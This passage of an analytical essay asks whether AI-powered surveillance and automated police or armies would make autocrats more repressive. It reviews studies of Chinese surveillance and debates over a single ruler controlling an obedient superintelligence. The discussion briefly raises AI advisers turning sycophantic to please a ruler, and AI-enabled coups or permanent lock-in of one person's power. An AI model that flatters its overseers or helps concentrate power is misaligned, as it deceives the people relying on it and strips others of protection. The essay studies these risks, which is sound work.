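Their explanation is that preventive repression also discourages the ruler's own supporters. When the state makes all political activity risky, people who benefit from the regime stay at home because they will probably keep what they have without acting. The regime's opponents lose if nobody acts, so some of them take the risk anyway. A ruler who can't repress hard enough to stop them may do better by ending preventive repression. His supporters then see that they could lose everything, and they come out to defend him. He is betting that he has enough of them, and the result can be a stronger regime, a peaceful transfer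 of power or a civil war.

An autocracy might also suddenly become freer because the ruler's police are too weak to prevent protests, which has little to do with his feeling secure. In the model, a ruler who can repress fully does so and creates a despotic regime. If AI gave every ruler that ability, none of them would need to bet on allowing protests, and they would have less need for supporters willing to defend them in the streets.

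That conclusion applies to a ruler who would be in danger if he allowed people to organise. A ruler whose machines could defeat any uprising would lose nothing by letting people march, and the model gives no reason for him to stop them.

### Evidence from digital surveillance

China offers the best evidence so far on what happens when surveillance becomes cheaper, because different places installed the same systems at different times. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) uses these differences to compare about 3,000 counties and urban districts. The main system was the Golden Shield Project, a national police network. It kept a list of people the police wanted to watch closely and used ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations to track them. If a petitioner on the list bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

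In Xu's theory, a ruler who can't tell his most determined opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy doesn't know whom to arrest. He therefore spends money on services for everyone to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. Surveillance lets him identify the radicals, and arresting them then becomes cheaper than keeping everyone else content.

The results fit this theory. About 40 prefectures, which each contain several counties, had finished the first phase by 2005. Their counties later spent between 4 and 12 percent more on public security than other counties, depending on the estimation method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so local governments weren't just moving money from social programs to the police.

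The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Known political detentions there almost doubled compared with other counties. The increase was small, about 0.1 detentions per county per year, or some 60 people a year across all the pilot counties. The database includes only cases that human rights groups heard about. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance, but the data can't show which.

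Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large incomes from oil or similar resources. A ruler who grew rich from AI could afford both surveillance and generous services, as some Gulf monarchies can. He might not cut welfare, but he would still find it easier to arrest people.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examine whether facial recognition reduces protest. Police bought more of it after unrest, so the researchers could not just compare cities with and without it. They used variation in the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather and which the police can't control. In places with little facial recognition, weather that favoured unrest noticeably increased it. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial-recognition AI reduced this effect by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by about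 half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by other branches of local government made no clear difference either, which suggests that police use mattered rather than a more modern administration. However, the estimate for AI without cameras is statistically rather weak. The data on unrest also come from news reports, so better censorship could make a place look calmer than it was. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because they found similar effects for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently from one another.

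A year after buying the technology, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small sign of the change described by Xu, who suggests that digital surveillance could lower the risk of a military takeover by making dictators less reliant on soldiers. Neither study measured that risk, and both examined older systems than today's AI models, which could read and summarise the messages of an entire population.

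Digital surveillance may also provoke less resentment than informers do. In a talk abstract in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reports that digital and human surveillance both deter people from taking part in politics, but argues that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much public resistance because it feels less intrusive. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that digital surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and revise their view of the risk. If so, a ruler who wanted lasting obedience would have to keep punishing at least some people.

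### Did violence fall, or only protest?

Visible protest was the only one of these outcomes that clearly fell. Known political detentions rose and then returned to the level of other counties. Neither Xu nor Beraja and colleagues measured killings or torture, so their work can't show whether violence fell. Across China, surveillance and repression grew together. Deng, Demes and Chen write in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* that the increasing suppression of civil rights and the spread of mass surveillance were the most significant change in Chinese politics and society between late 2012 and 2020. This doesn't show that the technology caused the repression, since Xi may have wanted both.

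When fewer people protest, violence can fall because soldiers have fewer crowds to shoot at. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) examines this in a model where technology makes it easier both for the opposition to organise and for the government to stop it. In the model, preventive repression rises and the opposition becomes less likely to get started.

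A government gains more from repression when the opposition makes more effort, so if organising becomes easier, the government represses more in response. If repression becomes easier, the opposition makes less effort, because it gains less from organising when the government represses more.

In Dragu and Lupu's model, the visible threat falls because repression has risen, whereas on the instrumental view, repression falls when the threat falls. A country could therefore have no protests, no massacres and few arrests even though its people are less free than before.

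Concealment makes repression even harder to measure. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a government that finds it easier to hide arrests. It makes fewer arrests in public but represses more overall, because repression becomes more worthwhile. Records from Brazil's truth commission fit this pattern, since under the military regime there was less concealed repression when more was visible, and vice versa. Digital surveillance is easier to disguise than a network of informers, so AI may well make repression easier to hide as well as easier to carry out.

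Titova and colleagues also estimated repression in Russia month by month from 2020 to 2025. Visible repression rose, as it does in the standard human rights indices, but their estimate of total repression stayed close to its maximum throughout. This suggests that the government was hiding more of its repression before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They inferred the total from visible repression and surveys of what Russians thought of activists, rather than by counting hidden cases, so the result depends on their model and on how honestly people answered.

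## Whether a ruler who needs no one would treat people better

If repression takes almost no effort or money and nobody can overthrow the ruler, how he treats people depends almost entirely on what he wants. Several writers on AI have tried to work out what such a ruler would want.

In a Forethought essay comparing a human takeover of the world with an AI takeover, Tom Davidson briefly suggests that a ruler might behave better after cementing his power. Davidson reasons that people with dark-triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness) often treat others badly because they gain something by it. Someone who already led the world, with amazing technology and plenty of everything, would gain much less.

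Davidson doesn't put much weight on this. He expects anyone willing to seize the world to be unusually self-obsessed. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to hurt others out of sadism or revenge, and neither motive disappears when a ruler is safe. Overall, he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

### Herd's case for secure power

Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) is much more optimistic. Herd imagines one person controlling an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He argues that power has corrupted people in the past because they had to compete for it and could lose it. Most monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they fell. Without the competition and the danger, Herd writes, "secure power probably purifies".

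He starts from the claim that most people, including most powerful people, wish others well more than they wish them ill. In the past, acting on that goodwill was expensive. A Russian noble who freed his serfs would have impoverished himself, so one who cared about them only a little kept them. A ruler with a superintelligence could make all his subjects richer than kings by asking for it, and would hardly notice the cost, so even a little goodwill would be enough for him to do it.

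Herd also blames many of the deaths under dictatorships on bad information. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, a party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He met the target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years, and later killed himself in disgrace. An honest AI adviser would have told Khrushchev that the promise was absurd. Herd expects that such an adviser would also correct the ruler's moral mistakes over decades or centuries. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask the AI whether they had a point.

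Herd puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and of a very bad one, in which a truly cruel person takes control, at 1 to 10 percent. He stresses that he is very unsure of these numbers, and he does not recommend a dictatorship. He would rather nobody built such an AI until people had better plans, but he thinks giving one to everybody would be even more dangerous, because someone would use it to invent new weapons.

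Herd regards past rulers as weak evidence because none of them was truly secure. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from Franco or Mao, but it also means that no past ruler can support his claim. The claim has to rest on psychology, and Herd accepts that the psychological research supports it only indirectly. His main historical example, late Russian serfdom, doesn't help much because everything he knows about it came from asking AI models. A ruler might also never feel as safe as Herd imagines, because he would have to trust the machines guarding him.

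Herd's odds also can't be read as the odds that repression would end, because he counts as "fairly good" a future locked into traditional values in which everyone is happy. A ruler who punished people for rejecting those values would still be repressing them, however rich they were. Herd lists among the risks a ruler who erases cultures or prevents moral progress, and he considers the erasure of cultures bad but better than extinction.

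### What the critics answered

Herd wrote his essay as part of a debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged and revised their statements roughly ten times over a month and still disagreed.

cousin_it argues that rulers have usually treated people worse when those people had less power over them. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his temperament can't explain the difference. Leopold wanted Congolese labour for the rubber trade, which a ruler with a superintelligence would not need. But the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, and it treated them terribly too.

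Herd answers that the settlers wanted the land, whereas his ruler would have more resources than he could ever use. cousin_it replies that the ruler still might not use them to help the people who already exist. He could help only the ones he liked, or create new beings he liked better, and the rest could do nothing about it.

They also disagree about how many rulers there would be. If several people controlled powerful AI and competed, cousin_it expects those who spent least on ordinary people to win. Herd thinks that even one percent of an economy growing that fast would give everyone more than they have ever had, and that intense competition wouldn't last long. Herd's argument is therefore weakest for the years before one person had clearly won.

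Herd's essay argued that the nobles who abused their serfs mostly did it for money or sex and seldom from sadism. A commenter objected that this is what ordinary evil looks like, because a person who badly harms others for a small gain cares very little about them. Herd answered that in his scenario there would be no more profit to make. This addresses greed, but a ruler could still hurt people for pleasure, which the commenter had also mentioned.

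Herd is probably right that a little kindness would go a long way if a ruler could act on it at no expense, but the same is true of a little spite. In the worked example of a ruler choosing how much to repress, even a mild taste for controlling people has a very large effect once police are nearly free. cousin_it has similarly argued elsewhere that powerful people have an urge to lord it over others as well as an urge to give to charity.

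cousin_it doubts that a ruler would tolerate an honest AI adviser, since rulers have always wanted yes-men. Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember having asked. But Herd concedes in a footnote that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this will lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic.

In 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him honestly about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued. Herd could fairly answer that Mao saw Peng as a rival, while an AI adviser would not be trying to replace him. But a ruler can dislike being wrong even when the adviser correcting him is no threat.

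Another commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People usually improve themselves because something in their lives feels wrong, and often only after distractions have stopped working, but a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The commenter asked readers to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, faces only the challenges he requests, and matures only if he asks to. He would be unlikely to become the best version of himself.

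Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone to change their values. He thought an average person's goodwill would be enough, since the ruler would only have to tell the AI to make life better for people. This is easier to defend than the claim that power purifies, but it is a different argument. His essay had said that a ruler's initial values probably wouldn't determine the long-term outcome, but those values matter a great deal if the ruler doesn't improve.

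One commenter expected a dictator to worry about what others think of him, as many physically safe and well-off people do today, and to shape culture so that people kept a high opinion of him. Herd answered that the easiest way to be liked is to treat people well, and that forced praise would lose much of its appeal.

Past rulers have often settled for forced praise. Ceauşescu had his officials assemble cheering crowds, Franco's courts tried drunks for insulting him, and Omani courts jailed activists for insulting the sultan. These rulers may also have feared that insults would threaten their rule. But a ruler who can't bear mockery would still have a reason to censor people even if an army of robots kept him in power.

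Readers of Davidson's essay argued about whether a ruler would want other people around. One pointed out that conquerors had practical reasons for being kind to some people. Hitler, for example, protected his inner circle because he needed it, and might have killed far more people if he could have replaced anyone with a machine he preferred. Another replied that once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. That is a good reason to think a ruler would keep people alive, but not that he would be kind to them, since he might enjoy their fear.

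### Would Putin's considered values be tolerable?

In April 2026 a similar argument began about a real ruler. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka (2026) asked about the Russian president's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what he would want if he knew every relevant fact, could make himself wiser and were under no pressure to hold on to power.

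Habryka thinks dictators do most of their evil to stay in office. He draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how leaders stay in power by keeping a small group of supporters happy. Putin has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and fake elections, and Habryka doubts that he enjoys it. He thinks Putin has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty, much like everyone else. Habryka also argues that people reach the top mainly through competence. He guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90 percent of people, which is bad but not monstrous, and that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are.

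Habryka compares Putin's values with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, which is a low bar. He accepts that Putin might keep thousands of personal enemies alive to torture them forever. But he argues that to outweigh the good in the rest of the universe, a ruler would have to create vast numbers of new people to torture, and very few would want to. That might be a reasonable way to compare whole futures, but a ruler who tortured his enemies forever after all danger had passed would not have stopped repressing people.

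Several people replied that some rulers enjoy domination itself. One had met many people like this among students who won scholarships for their "leadership potential", and said they relished crushing others' wills. Another thought Putin with a superintelligence would be worse than human extinction.

A different objection was that ruthlessness learned as a means can become an end. Someone who has spent thirty years punishing weakness to stay in power may come to see it as right, and defend it even after it has stopped being useful. Habryka replied that reflection tends to undo such habits, because people get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone differently and try not to cling to accidents of their history.

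The historical evidence is mixed. Kádár governed for another quarter of a century after his reprisals without repeating anything like them, so the habit of repression is not always permanent. In Saudi Arabia, executions reached record levels after Mohammed bin Salman defeated his rivals.

Habryka's reply also assumes that the ruler reflects at all. A critic noted a few weeks later that the order of events could matter too. If Hitler had gained perfect knowledge first, he might have realised that he had blamed the Jews for things they hadn't caused, but if he had first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might have made his hatred permanent, whatever he learned later. The ideal conditions in Habryka's question rule out some of these failures, but a real ruler could choose his own conditions and could choose to stay exactly as he was.

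### A survey on endless punishment

Herd guessed in the discussion that fewer than one person in a hundred has more sadism than empathy, though he expects such people to be more common among the powerful. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and colleagues, reports a survey which suggests that sadism may be the wrong thing to count. They asked 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria.

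One statement read, "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", and added that this hell should make all evil people suffer extremely, forever. To guard against careless answers, Althaus and colleagues counted only people who agreed, chose "forever" when separately asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and thought at least one percent of humanity deserved this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

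These figures probably overstate how many people would really do it, since agreeing with a survey statement is very different from torturing someone. The questions were also abstract, people click through online surveys quickly, translations may differ in meaning, and the samples did not represent whole countries.

But the answers do show a gap in Herd's argument. Wanting to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25). Many of these people presumably saw the punishment as justice, so someone could be kind to most people, take no pleasure in pain and still want some people to suffer forever. Security would not necessarily make such a ruler more lenient. Althaus and colleagues expect fanatics to resist further reflection and try to lock in their values, because they are already certain they are right.

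### When rulers no longer need people's work

Nobody can observe the psychology of an all-powerful ruler, but we can ask how AI would change the conditions that helped bring about past relaxations of repression. One was the ruler's need for people's labour, as in China and Hungary.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The intelligence curse* that AI could end rulers' need for their people. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because they produce wealth and can threaten those in power. A government that depends on taxing its people's work has a reason to build schools and roads, and eventually to allow some freedom. If AI did the work, the government would lose that reason.

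Income from AI can be compared with the oil income of rentier states, but it could have a stronger effect, because oil states still need some workers and know that the oil may run out or lose its value. Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while preparing for an economy less dependent on oil. A government living off AI might never need to prepare for such a change.

But oil states have not all behaved alike. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both of which had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

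Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats in oil-rich countries build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. That is a bad sign for people under a ruler with loyal AI. Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work against a government that could spot nearly every plot and defeat any uprising with drones. Norway shared its oil wealth without such a threat, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found the oil.

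A ruler with enough machines would have no use for forced labour, and so would have one less reason to coerce people. Stalin's camps, the Congo's rubber trade and the Gulf's sponsorship system for migrant workers all existed at least partly to get labour out of people. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), which looks at poorer countries, describes the change as one from exploitation to exclusion. Colonial rule, however brutal, depended on people, whereas an economy run by AI might have no place for them.

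Excluded people could be free from forced labour and still be desperately poor. Herd answers that looking after them would cost next to nothing. Rich countries already do a good deal for people who will never repay them, such as the very old, so governments are not generous only to people they need. But voters helped bring about much of that spending and could punish governments that cut it. Under a ruler who needed nobody, people would have to rely on him to stay generous.

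Rulers might still want foreign goodwill after they no longer need their people's labour. A ruler of one AI-run country among several might want trade, allies or respectability, as Franco's government did, but someone who ruled the whole world would have no foreign governments to please.

### When machines replace soldiers and officials

Some past relaxations also depended on elites who could restrain one another. Stalin's heirs needed army officers to arrest Beria, and AI could remove the need for such officers.

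According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. They can refuse orders, and if the government treats them or their families badly enough, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build an army and police force of totally loyal drones and robots that would put down any uprising.

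Seizing power might also take fewer people. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group could carry one out with highly advanced AI systems. The group would owe less to others. Past dictators had to share offices and money with the generals and party bosses who had put them in power, and those people sometimes became strong enough to restrain them.

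Elites have not always protected ordinary people, though. A ruler with no rivals would have no reason to order the kind of massacre that van der Maat attributes to power struggles, and no general could push him into one by threatening a coup. So a ruler who didn't need elites would be free of their restraint, but one cause of some of the worst violence would also be gone.

A small group might instead control the AI together. Herd thinks this would be safer than a single ruler, provided that the AI prevented members from gaining by fighting each other. To see roughly why, suppose any one person has a 5 percent chance of being truly cruel. If five people decide by majority and their characters are unrelated, the chance that at least three of them are cruel is only about 0.1 percent.

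In practice the members of a ruling group would tend to have similar characters, because people choose allies who resemble them and learn to go along with the strongest. Members of Stalin's inner circle, for example, signed execution lists with him. The members would also have to keep ruling as a group. In Boix and Svolik's model, the threat of rebellion deters a leader from breaking the agreement. Here the AI would have to punish a leader who broke it, so the members would need to be sure that none of them could secretly change its instructions.

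Even a stable group might protect only its own members. Unlike Stalin's heirs, leaders who relied on machines for their safety could protect themselves without making anyone else safer, because they could still use those machines to watch everyone else.

### When the founder doesn't have to die

The Soviet and Chinese relaxations came only after Stalin and Mao died. Some readers of Davidson's essay took comfort in the thought that a tyrant will eventually die and his heirs may want things to go better for everyone. Another reader replied that a ruler with very advanced AI might become immortal and would probably have superhuman protection from assassins.

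This is speculative, since nobody knows whether AI will lead to treatments that stop ageing. But even a few extra decades of life for a ruler could matter to officials waiting for him to die, as some did under Stalin and Mao.

Herd would say that a long life gives a ruler time to change. He asks whether anyone could hold a grudge for centuries, and doubts that a ruler would give up the freedom to change his mind. There is some historical support for his view, because Franco, Kádár and Chiang Kai-shek all relaxed repression while still in power. But they faced pressure from overflowing prisons, foreign governments or disorganised police, and a ruler with loyal AI might face none.

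Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that repression rose late in very long periods of rule is also discouraging. Perhaps these rulers were ill and worried about the succession, and a cure for ageing might reduce such repression. Or perhaps decades of getting their own way had made them worse. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and the two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about an immortal ruler.

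Some people might also choose to make their values permanent. In the discussion of Putin's values, one commenter thought a religious ruler might do this so that he never lost his faith. A ruler could also instruct his machines to enforce his rules after he died. His successors would then not have the chance to relax repression that Khrushchev and Deng had.
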